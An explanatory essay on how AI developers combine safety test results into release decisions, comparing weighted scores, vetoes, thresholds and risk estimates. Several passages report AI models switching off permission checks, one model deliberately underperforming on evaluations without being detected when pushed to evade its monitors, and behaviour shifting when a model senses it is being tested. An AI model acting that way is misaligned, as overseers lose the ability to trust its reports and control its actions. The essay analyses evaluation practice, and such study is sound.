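# When to combine AI safety evaluation results into a single deployment decision

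## How does a set of safety tests become a decision to release a model?

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems available, test each new model for safety before release. They check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether its protections withstand attack, and whether it takes actions nobody asked for. The results rarely all support the same course of action, but the developer still has to choose one.

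Aggregation means combining several evaluation results into fewer, and eventually into one decision. A developer can do this early, with a score or a threshold, or late, by having people weigh the separate findings. The choice matters most when results conflict, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was better aligned than its predecessor and more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). But it was also harder to monitor, and it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability.

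### What the tests measure

Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that a computer runs and marks. They take days rather than weeks and make it easy to compare a new model with the last one. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, warned in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that benchmarks often connect only indirectly to real-world risks.

Expert red-teaming resembles a real attack more closely. Specialists act as attackers, try to get dangerous help from the model, and rate how much they got. It is slow, and the ratings depend on a few people. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, two chemistry experts judged the model's help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4.

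In safeguard tests, testers try to defeat the measures that reduce the chance or size of harm from a model, such as refusal training, access limits and monitoring. Alignment tests check for harmful or unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. For example, OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

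These numbers have no common unit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports expert ratings from 0 to 4, task scores between 0 and 1, and AUROC figures, which measure how well a set of predictions separates two classes. It also reports that the model worked around a safety control or switched off permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. For the next version, Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that a team would have needed 15 working days to do the same research without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this figure from the later system card.

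Nobody knows how large a change in a virology score is equivalent to one evaded permission check. A higher score also means more risk on the virology test but less risk on a test of jailbreak resistance. The expert scale only ranks answers, so the step from 2 ("saves expert meaningful time") to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The tests also did not all use the same version of the model. Anthropic's red-teamers mostly used an earlier snapshot without safeguards, while the automated tests on novel biological weapons ran on the final version.

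### Five stages

Results pass through five stages from a model's first test answer to its release. The last column shows how the work is usually divided, though this varies by company.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who combines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Single answers, designs or transcripts | A mark for each | Graders, human or automated |
| Test score | The marks from one test | A number | The evaluation team |
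| Risk finding | Scores and expert reports on one kind of risk | A finding, often about a threshold | Assessors and subject experts |
| Residual risk | The finding, plus evidence about safeguards | A level of remaining risk | Safety staff, sometimes with senior leaders |
| Decision | All the remaining findings | Terms of release, or no release | Senior leaders |

Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.1 illustrate the steps from safety tests to a release decision. In one test, the model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. A grader checks the designs for each of ten pathogens against five criteria. This step already combines results, because a pathogen counts as a success only if the model meets all five. Anthropic doubts these grades because the grader may reject some designs that could work and pass some that could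 not.

The score on one test is simply that Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen in ten. Other tests require a less obvious choice of score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.2. A judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10 for how much the model's sense of being tested affected its behavior, and Anthropic publishes the share rated 6 or higher, which was 43%. A cut-off of 5 or 8 could give a different percentage for the same transcripts. Reporting an average involves a similar choice. On a task about predicting how RNA sequences behave, the model's average over eight attempts beat the 90th-percentile human participant, while one attempt beat the best participant. For someone worried about misuse, the best attempt may matter more than the average, since an attacker can try again.

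Next, assessors turn scores into a finding for each kind of risk, usually by judging whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, which describes what a model must be able to do before the developer's framework requires extra safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just over Anthropic's 0.80 mark for notable capability. On a virology quiz with images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. On the DNA test, it fell well short of even the "low concern" level, which requires success with all ten pathogens.

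Anthropic did not use a formula to combine these results. It wrote that, taken with the rest of the evidence, they support the view that the model "may cross" CB-1, and it chose to treat the threshold as crossed. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic dropped the "may" and wrote that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. Mythos 5.1 passed a preset mark on both of the relevant automated tests, but Anthropic still concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. Red-teamers had reported weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and plans that ignored practical limits, and the assessors gave those reports more weight than the test scores.

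The Frontier Model Forum treats this kind of expert judgement as a normal part of the process. Mowshowitz is blunter: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and he agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. But he objects that Anthropic never specified what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The objection is fair, because outsiders cannot check the finding without a stated trigger.

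Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Some developers' frameworks use capability findings to determine which safeguards are required, while others also require a second assessment once the safeguards are in place. For CB-1, Anthropic relies on filters that block dangerous exchanges in real time, access controls, payments to people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. It judged the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight separate claims and then gives one overall assessment. The claims include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at covert action and that known misalignment will do little harm. Evidence from outside the planned tests can change the overall assessment. Incidents during cybersecurity evaluations led Anthropic to raise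 its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low.

In the last stage, developers combine all remaining findings, including those on biology, cyber and misalignment, into one decision about deployment. Published procedures give the least guidance on this stage. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers' frameworks tend to accept or reject each risk separately and often leave the combined judgement implicit or omit it. The harms include financial loss, mass casualties, loss of public trust and violations of rights, and it is unclear whether any common scale fits them. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

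Senior people usually decide whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's procedure, in which the evaluation team reports any crossed threshold to the head of the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and reviews the tests of those safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision". The Frontier Model Forum sees a benefit in having different people assess and decide, since this shields the assessors from pressure to launch.

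Besides releasing a model or withholding it, a developer can delay, add safeguards and test again, release in steps, or restrict who gets access. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The split was still in place in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted form. OpenAI similarly planned to give a group of testers Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first. To choose between a better filter, a shorter list of users and a delay, a leader needs to know which risk is causing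 the problem, and an overall score does not include that information.

### Early and late aggregation

Some aggregation is unavoidable. No executive will read the records of 54,000 simulated coding tasks, and even one who asks for all the evidence will get rates, ratings and summaries that other people chose. The dispute is over when to combine the results, what rule to use, and who writes that rule or makes a judgement instead.

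Early aggregation combines results by a preset rule before the decision-makers see them. The rule might compute a composite score, which is a single number made from the scores on several criteria (dimensions of the judgement, such as cyber misuse). Or it might set a threshold that, when crossed, triggers a required response. Late aggregation keeps results separate until the decision-makers weigh them together.

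A rule written in advance is harder to bend towards the answer a company wants in the week before a launch. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar reason for preregistration, in which assessors write down their methods and scoring criteria before they start. It also warns that, because the science is so young, flaws in a test often appear only while the test is running, and a team committed to its plan may then be stuck with a bad measure.

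Real procedures mix strict rules with judgement. Anthropic associates a preset range of scores with a tier of harmful manipulation, and a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored inside that range on a test of running influence campaigns. A strict rule would have settled the finding on that score alone. Anthropic instead classed the result as inconclusive, because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and its targets were simulated people. These reasons are respectable, but a developer in a hurry could find similar ones for many unwelcome results, and readers of the system card have to take the judgement largely on trust.

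Some of the combining fits neither definition neatly. Anthropic's assessors reached the CB-2 finding by judgement rather than a fixed rule, but anyone further up the company who relies on it is using evidence that others have already combined, so it matters who the assessors are. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's biological finding for Mythos 5.2 but rejected its finding on automated AI research, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was already speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

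### Two invented models

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a developer has two finished models and has found a way to score both on a common scale from 0 to 100 on each of four criteria, where higher is always safer. "Ease of monitoring" means how readily overseers can tell what a model is doing from its outputs and written reasoning.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 90 | 75 |
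| Cyber misuse | 90 | 75 |
| Misaligned action | 90 | 75 |
| Ease of monitoring | 30 | 75 |

A plain average does not show which model is safer to release, because both score 75. The case for A is that it does better on every criterion that concerns a specific harm, and that poor monitoring injures nobody by itself. The case for B is that A's 30 for monitoring is a reason to doubt one of its 90s, because overseers who cannot follow what A is doing have less reason to trust a test in which it appeared to behave well.

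The worry has some basis. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. But across the company's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, and someone defending A could cite that result just as fairly.

The comparison also depends on the terms of release. Model A might be acceptable for a few vetted customers whose activity the developer can monitor by other means, while Model B might be acceptable for the general public with stronger filters against misuse. Even if two people agreed on all eight scores and the terms of release, they could still disagree about which model is safer.

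## What does a weighted safety score assume?

A disagreement about Models A and B may come from how much each person cares about monitoring. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of formal methods for comparing options on several criteria, expresses that difference in numbers. Its best-known method is the additive model, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook and which produces a weighted average. The average is easy to calculate, and nearly all the assumptions are made before that step.

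### Building the score

The analyst begins by choosing criteria, which should cover everything that matters to the decision without counting anything twice. If a developer scores both "cyber misuse" and "help with writing malware", a model that writes malware loses points twice for largely the same danger.

Next, the analyst turns the test results into values on a common scale, usually 0 to 100. This takes judgement, because the same results can justify very different values depending on what kind of harm the developer fears. Suppose one fix cuts the rate at which a model evades permission checks from 1% to 0.1%, and another cuts it further to 0.01%. If harm grows in proportion to the number of evasions, the first fix is worth ten times as much as the second. But if a single evasion is enough for a disaster and the model will run 10,000 times, the first fix is almost worthless, because at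 least one evasion remains practically certain. The second fix lowers that chance to about 63%.

The analyst then gives each criterion a weight, multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here V(a) is the overall score of model a, v₁(a) is its value on the first criterion, and w₁ is the weight of that criterion. No weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1.

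With equal weights of 0.25, the formula gives the plain average, and Models A and B tie at 75. B scores 75 whatever the weights, but A's score varies because it has three 90s and a 30 for monitoring. If the developer puts 0.4 on biological misuse and 0.2 on each of the others, A scores 36 + 18 + 18 + 6 = 78 and leads B. If the developer puts the 0.4 on monitoring instead, A scores 66, nine points behind B.

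Because A has the same score on each of the other three criteria, only the weight on monitoring affects its total. With a monitoring weight of w, A scores 90 − 60w, which equals 75 when w is 0.25. Anyone who gives monitoring less than a quarter of the total weight should prefer A, and anyone who gives it more should prefer B. Two colleagues who disagree over whether the weight should be 0.1 or 0.2 don't need to settle it, because A scores higher with either weight.

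### What a weight means

In the additive model, weights set how many points on one criterion make up for losing a point on another. With weights of 0.4 on biological misuse and 0.2 on cyber misuse, one point of biological safety is worth two points of cyber safety. Most people, when asked for weights, say how important each criterion is. Such a rating has no definite meaning if it ignores the range that the scale covers, because what a point is worth depends on that range.

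Suppose the developer redraws each scale so that the worse of the two models gets 0 and the better gets 100. Model A now has 100 on three criteria and 0 on monitoring, and B has the reverse. With the same equal weights, A now wins by 75 to 25 instead of tying with B, even though no test result has changed and nobody has changed their mind about what is important. The outcome changes because A's leads were only 15 points each on the old scales, while B's lead on monitoring was 45, and the new scales stretch all four to 100. To restore the tie, the developer has to set the weight on monitoring to one half and the other three to one sixth each.

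Swing weighting is the standard way to avoid this mistake. The decision-makers imagine a model that scores worst on every criterion and choose the criterion they would most like to raise from worst to best. They give that improvement, or swing, 100 points and rate the other swings against it. If they give 100 to the swing on biological misuse and 50 to each of the other three, dividing by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Someone who thinks monitoring is vital can still give it a small weight if its scale runs only from "easy to monitor" to "very easy to monitor".

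The UK Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for officials, warns that both scoring and weighting build in a judgement about whose preferences count. The method does not settle whose should, and the manual asks analysts to address the question openly. It lists experts, ministers, senior officials, the public and the people affected as possible answers. For an AI developer, the candidates might be its safety staff, its executives, or the people who would suffer if a safeguard failed, and these groups would probably choose different weights.

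### When adding is a mistake

Justifying a weighted sum takes more than good weights. Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction to the theory traces the foundations of the additive model to conjoint measurement, a set of results from economics and psychology in the early 1960s. The central condition is preferential independence, which means that if two models are equal on some criteria, raising or lowering the level they share does not change which model is preferred. With three or more criteria, the additive model requires this to hold whichever criteria the models are equal on.

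Safety criteria can easily violate the condition. Suppose a developer can accept a slightly worse score on misaligned action in exchange for a better one on cyber misuse. It might make this trade when monitoring is good, because overseers would catch most unauthorised actions before they did much damage, but refuse it when monitoring is poor. The value of a point on misaligned action then depends on the monitoring score, and fixed weights can't represent that dependence. The usual remedies are to merge misaligned action and monitoring into one criterion, such as "harm from misaligned action that overseers fail to stop", or to use a formula with a term for their interaction.

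A low score on one criterion can also give a reason to doubt the score on another, as A's 30 for monitoring does for its 90 for misaligned action. In that case, the developer should correct the doubtful score before combining the scores. If the assessors decide that the evidence supports only 60 for misaligned action, A's equal-weight average falls from 75 to 67.5. Raising the weight on monitoring would also lower A's total, but it would penalise any model that scored low on monitoring, even if its other scores were sound.

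### Rules that allow less compensation

A compensatory rule lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad one on another. The weighted average is fully compensatory, meaning it allows this at a constant rate and without limit. A model with three scores of 100 and a zero for monitoring would average 75, the same as B. Other formulas allow less compensation.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
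| Average, equal weights | 75 | 75 |
| Weighted average, 0.4 on biological misuse | 78 | 75 |
| Weighted average, 0.4 on ease of monitoring | 66 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | about 68 | 75 |
| Minimum | 30 | 75 |

To compute the geometric mean, the analyst multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. This penalises uneven scores, because a point gained at 30 raises the result three times as much as a point gained at 90, and a zero on any scale makes the result zero. But the method requires a meaningful zero, which most safety scales lack. If the developer numbered the scales from 100 to 200 instead, B's lead would shrink from nearly seven points to about two, even though the models had not changed.

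The minimum takes the worst score and ignores the rest, so a high score can't compensate for a low one. Model A gets the same result as a model that scores 30 on everything, and only an improvement in monitoring would raise it. That may be right if any single weakness could lead to catastrophe, but it makes the result depend entirely on one measurement, perhaps from the worst-designed test. The minimum still needs a common scale, since someone has to decide that 30 on monitoring is worse than 75 on biology.

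### Votes and vetoes

Within MCDA, the main alternatives to the additive model are outranking methods, which compare options in pairs to determine whether one is at least as good as the other. *ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Mousseau and Roy, 2016) dates the first of them to the mid-1960s, when Bernard Roy and colleagues at the consultancy SEMA proposed ELECTRE I.

An ELECTRE comparison works like a vote with a right of veto. To test whether A is at least as good as B, the analyst adds up the weights of the criteria on which A does at least as well. A wins three of the four criteria, so with equal weights it has 0.75 of the vote, which passes if the required majority is, say, 0.7. The weights measure voting power, so the size of a win does not matter.

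The size of a loss does matter. *Outranking methods* (2019), a set of notes on the technique, gives each criterion a veto threshold. If A scores below B by more than that threshold on any criterion, the claim that A is at least as good as B fails, whatever majority of criteria supports it. A trails B by 45 points on monitoring, so a veto threshold of 40 blocks A, while a threshold of 50 does not. A later version, ELECTRE III, makes the veto more gradual by giving each criterion a degree of opposition between 0 and 1.

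Blocking A does not make B the winner, because B does at least as well as A only on monitoring, which carries 0.25 of the weight. With a veto threshold of 40, neither model outranks the other, so the method leaves them incomparable and a person has to decide. This is a fair description of the evidence, since A has the broader case but its one weakness is too large to ignore. The veto threshold is a judgement as open to dispute as any weight, and here choosing 40 rather than 50 changes the result.

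### What voting theory shows about benchmarks

It would be convenient to avoid common scales altogether, let each test rank the models, and combine the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this always has a cost. Suppose there are at least three models and two criteria, and the rule must turn any possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking. Arrow's theorem rules out meeting all of these conditions at once:

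- If every criterion ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single criterion always gets its way.
- The order of two models depends only on how the criteria rank those two, and not on any third model.

In 2024, Zhang and Hardt applied the theorem to benchmarks with many tasks and described a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the model rankings differ from task to task, the more easily a trivial change can reorder the overall ranking. This is a problem for safety testing because developers want tests that measure different things.

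Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for both kinds of failure in results for 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with separate measures of accuracy, speed and length of answer. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so majority voting produced a cycle. Such cycles appeared in 51 subjects. Averaging the ranks instead removes the cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. On high school world history, adding Llama-2 to the list reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

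A majority vote can still give a consistent ranking, because real rankings are not arbitrary. This happens, for example, when the models can be placed along a line so that each measure's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance on either side. Gordienko and colleagues found that this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. An evaluation team can run the same check on its own tests before relying on a vote. A related paper on leaderboard claims, *Position* (2026), notes that a low win rate may come from weak performance or from conflict between tasks, and treats the link between a benchmark's variety and the stability of its rankings as an open problem.

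Arrow's theorem does not rule out the additive model, because that model uses the sizes of the differences between scores as well as their order. If the scales are fixed in advance, adding a third model, C, cannot change the scores of models A and B. But the developer has to assume that ten points on biology can be compared with ten on monitoring, which Arrow's framework does not require. The theorem is also about rankings, while a release decision often concerns a single model. It matters most when a developer chooses between several candidate versions or justifies a release by comparison with models already on the market.

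### Scores in use

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has tried both a strict rule and one that lets good results offset bad ones. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes the trial version, which used the strict rule. A system's overall grade was the lowest of its grades on seven hazards. The designers chose this rule to avoid overstating safety. Five of the 13 systems were graded high risk overall, but only three of them were high risk on every hazard. The other two might have received a better grade under a more forgiving rule.

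The full version, AILuminate v1.0, sends a system 1,000 prompts on each of 12 hazards, from hate speech to weapons of mass destruction, then pools the 12,000 responses and calculates the percentage that break its rules (*AILuminate*, 2025). It divides this by the same percentage for a reference built from two of the best-scoring small open models. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good" and 3 or more earns "Poor". "Excellent" requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%.

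Pooling can hide a bad result. Suppose systems are tested on 12 hazards, with 1,000 responses for each, and the reference system breaks the rules in 1% of its responses on every hazard. Another system breaks them in 6% of its responses on weapons and never on the other hazards. Its weapons rate is six times the reference rate, which is graded "Poor", but its overall rate is 0.5%, half the reference rate, which is graded "Very Good". MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so a careful reader would find the problem. However, the overall grade is meant for non-technical people with yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release this system?", and they are the least likely to check the hazard grades.

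A grade measured against a reference can also change when other companies' models do. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, cautions that a good grade does not mean a system is "risk free". The benchmark also does not cover expert attackers, whom a frontier developer has to worry about most.

EuroSafeAI's index of model alignment is a plain average of component scores. In EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, DeepSeek V4 Flash has component scores of 48, 96 and 68. The average is 71, which is graded "Good", although the lowest component score, 48, would be graded "Poor" if it were the overall score.

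The other well-known composite scores grade developers, so they cannot be used to decide whether a particular model is safe to release, but their scoring rules involve the same choices. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert gave letter grades in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six results.

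In the index, higher grades in other domains can offset a low one. OpenAI has a C overall despite a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable systems. Meta has a D+ overall despite an F for existential safety. If the institute had used each company's lowest domain grade instead, Anthropic and OpenAI, which rank first and second, would have tied on D+.

The index uses late aggregation within each domain and early aggregation across domains. Reviewers can respond to evidence that a formula would miss. However, their individual grades are confidential, so an outsider can recalculate the final average but not the domain grades behind it. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts set their own weights and keeping their grading consistent.

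SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, uses fixed weights throughout. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They weighted the criteria by their own view of how much each matters, took weighted averages, and gave equal weight to four broad dimensions. For some criteria they took the higher of two scores, so a company could earn full marks by either of two routes. Elsewhere, strong areas offset weak ones. xAI scored 5% on risk treatment, which covers safeguards, and NVIDIA scored 14%, but both scored 16% overall.

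The four dimensions have unequal influence on a company's total even though they are weighted equally. Scores for risk governance ranged from 7% to 49%, while those for risk analysis ranged from 5% to 28%. Differences in governance could move the total by more than ten points, and differences in risk analysis by less than six. Swing weighting addresses this problem, which weights based on importance alone do not solve.

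Nested weights can also leave a criterion with almost no effect on the total score. A table of SaferAI's ratings in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) includes a criterion for whether a company has defined how it makes go/no-go decisions. This criterion made up 25% of the decision-making score, which made up 25% of the governance score, which made up 25% of the total. A company with no procedure for deciding whether to release a model would have lost at most 1.6 points out of 100.

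### Are scores worth having?

The best argument for a score is that other people can see how it works and object. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a composite score called RiskRubric with explicit weights. It announced in *Industry Leadership* that it would cut the weight on security from 25% to 20% and replace the criterion for reputation, which had mixed up a vendor's track record with its model's behaviour, with one for whether a service stays within its limits. A customer who cares mostly about security can point to the exact change they dislike. SaferAI gives reasons for each of its 780 scores, so a company can dispute a single one and work out how much difference it makes. The weights that committee members apply in a discussion are much harder to find, and the members may not know their own.

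A score also applies the same formula to every model. Executives might weigh monitoring heavily for one release and lightly for the next because a competitor has just launched something, and a fixed formula would expose the change. Psychologists have evidence on whether formulas also lead to better decisions than expert judgement.

Scores can look more precise than they are, as critics point out. Model A would lose its 78 to 75 lead over Model B if each of its scores were five points too high, and AILuminate's own error bands can span more than one grade. Teams can handle this problem by reporting a range. *Preference Programming*, a review of weighting methods, covers techniques that work with incomplete information about what decision-makers want. If a team can agree only that monitoring deserves a weight between 0.1 and 0.2, A scores between 78 and 84 and beats B throughout. If the agreed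 range is 0.2 to 0.3, A scores between 72 and 78, and the team has not yet settled which model scores higher. Ranges do not fix a poor choice of criteria, though. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute has Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to what each rating counts. Their rating looks only at written commitments, while others include safety research and reports on individual models.

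Gaming is harder to deal with. A developer that wants a higher total will improve whatever is easiest to improve. With equal weights, ten more points on cyber misuse raise Model A's total as much as ten more on monitoring, even if monitoring is the real weakness. Training a model on the test can also raise its score without making it safer. MLCommons guards against this by keeping secret its official prompts and the details of the AI models that mark the answers, while publishing the grading formula. This is sensible, but outsiders have to trust the marking.

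People inside a company can also game the weights. After seeing the results for A and B, anyone who wants to launch A only has to argue for a monitoring weight of 0.2, which sounds reasonable. Setting the weights before testing prevents this, but it has the same drawback as preregistering a test.

Even a score with good weights is only an input to the decision. The manual from the Department for Communities and Local Government makes the final choice a separate stage, because no formal technique can include every judgement the decision needs, such as how the world may change. It adds that decision-makers may then ask for a new option and return to the analysis. With Models A and B, they might sensibly ask for a version of A that is easier to monitor.

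## What do pass-or-fail thresholds add, and where do they go wrong?

Under a weighted score, Model A can lose points for being hard to monitor, but good results elsewhere can make up for them. A developer that finds this unacceptable can set a minimum for each criterion and refuse to release any model that misses one. This rule is non-compensatory, meaning that even the highest biology score can't make up for failing on monitoring.

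If the developer sets the minimum at 50 on all four criteria, Model A fails with three 90s and a 30, while Model B passes with four 75s. If the minimum is 80, both fail, but A misses it once and B misses it four times. Counting failures would make B look worse, even though B misses by 5 points each time and A misses by 50.

Thresholds have a practical advantage over scores because each criterion can keep its own unit. A developer can require fewer than one evaded permission check in 10,000 runs and an expert rating below 2 without deciding how many evasions equal one rating point. But someone still has to decide how strict to be on each criterion, and being stricter on monitoring than on biology has much the same effect as giving monitoring a larger weight.

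According to Georgetown University's CSET, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI holds that providers should release a model only when every systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale dangers, is at an acceptable level. Older industries sometimes allow trade-offs between risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a company may accept more of one risk if it has cut other risks by at least as much.

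*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the American rocket launch industry once had separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total permitted risk hardly changed, but a launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and almost no other risk would have failed under the old rule and would pass under the new one.

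The risks allowed under separate limits also add up. A developer that lists ten independent dangers and accepts a 1% chance of each has accepted nearly a 10% chance that at least one will happen. A limit should therefore be stricter the fewer dangers it covers.

### Scores, capabilities and risks

A developer can set a threshold on a test score, a capability or an estimated risk. Anthropic's 0.80 mark on long virology tasks is a threshold on a score. Anyone with the results can check whether a model reached it, but the score alone does not show how much harm the model could do.

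A capability threshold describes something closer to what people fear, such as a model that can automate a cyberattack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. But someone has to judge whether a set of test results shows that a model can do this.

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

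Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind, because harm is what society cares about. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyber and biological dangers. A company that sets capability thresholds without reference to risk may accept far more danger in one field than in another and not notice.

But risk is much harder to estimate than capability. Testers can try to draw a capability out of a model, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Evaluators have few past incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare events that nobody may have foreseen. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers and weak points in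 society.

For a danger that already exists, such as cybercrime, a risk threshold should usually limit the increase that a model causes, but the baseline for measuring that increase is open to dispute. The increase may be small if a developer measures it against a world that already contains its competitors' models. If every developer uses that baseline, each can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the others.

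Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is too much. It then maps the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm and estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to release the model. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform these decisions, but not to settle them until the estimates become more reliable.

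### From a benchmark to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) tried to produce such estimates in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They studied one step of an imagined attack on a large company, in which a criminal group makes and deploys malware. They assumed the group had a 25% chance of success without AI.

They then showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of these in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers, and revised them. Their estimates were 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that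 had mastered the benchmark.

Those ranges rest on very few people. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers dropped the answers of two who had misread the question. The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed. One thought such a model would help criminal groups a lot, because many of them lack technical skill. The other thought isolated puzzles show little about the messy work of building real malware. More Cybench results would not settle that disagreement, because the groups differ on how to interpret them.

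*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to whole attacks. Analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They first estimate these for a world without AI, and experts then revise the estimates for a model with a given benchmark score. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a spread of possible annual damage. The aim is to support statements such as "above this score, we are 90% confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion", which a decision-maker can compare with a risk threshold.

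This kind of model can also reveal dangers that separate capability thresholds miss. Suppose an attack has two steps. A criminal group has a 10% chance of completing the first and, if it succeeds, a 10% chance of completing the second, so 1% of attacks succeed. If an AI model raises both chances to 30%, 9% of attacks succeed. A developer that set its threshold at 40% for each step would pass the AI model on both, even though it makes the attack nine times as likely to succeed.

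In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against a smaller business, and language models simulating experts estimated it in all nine. With the best AI of the time, the estimated risk rose in seven scenarios. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so some of the fall may not be real.

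In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. That gap is too wide for a pass-or-fail decision. If one panel estimates annual damage at $300 million and another at $3 billion, a model would pass a $1 billion limit under the first estimate and fail it under the second. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

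Unlike capability thresholds, risk estimates can account for the terms of release. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply expected harm by a factor for how widely a developer opens access. In their central example, a model that can carry out a whole network intrusion stays below $1 billion in added annual harm only if its exposure to misuse falls to about 1.5% of what public access would bring. They chose the inputs themselves and call the result illustrative, but the calculation shows how the same model could fail if released to the public and pass if limited to a small group of vetted users.

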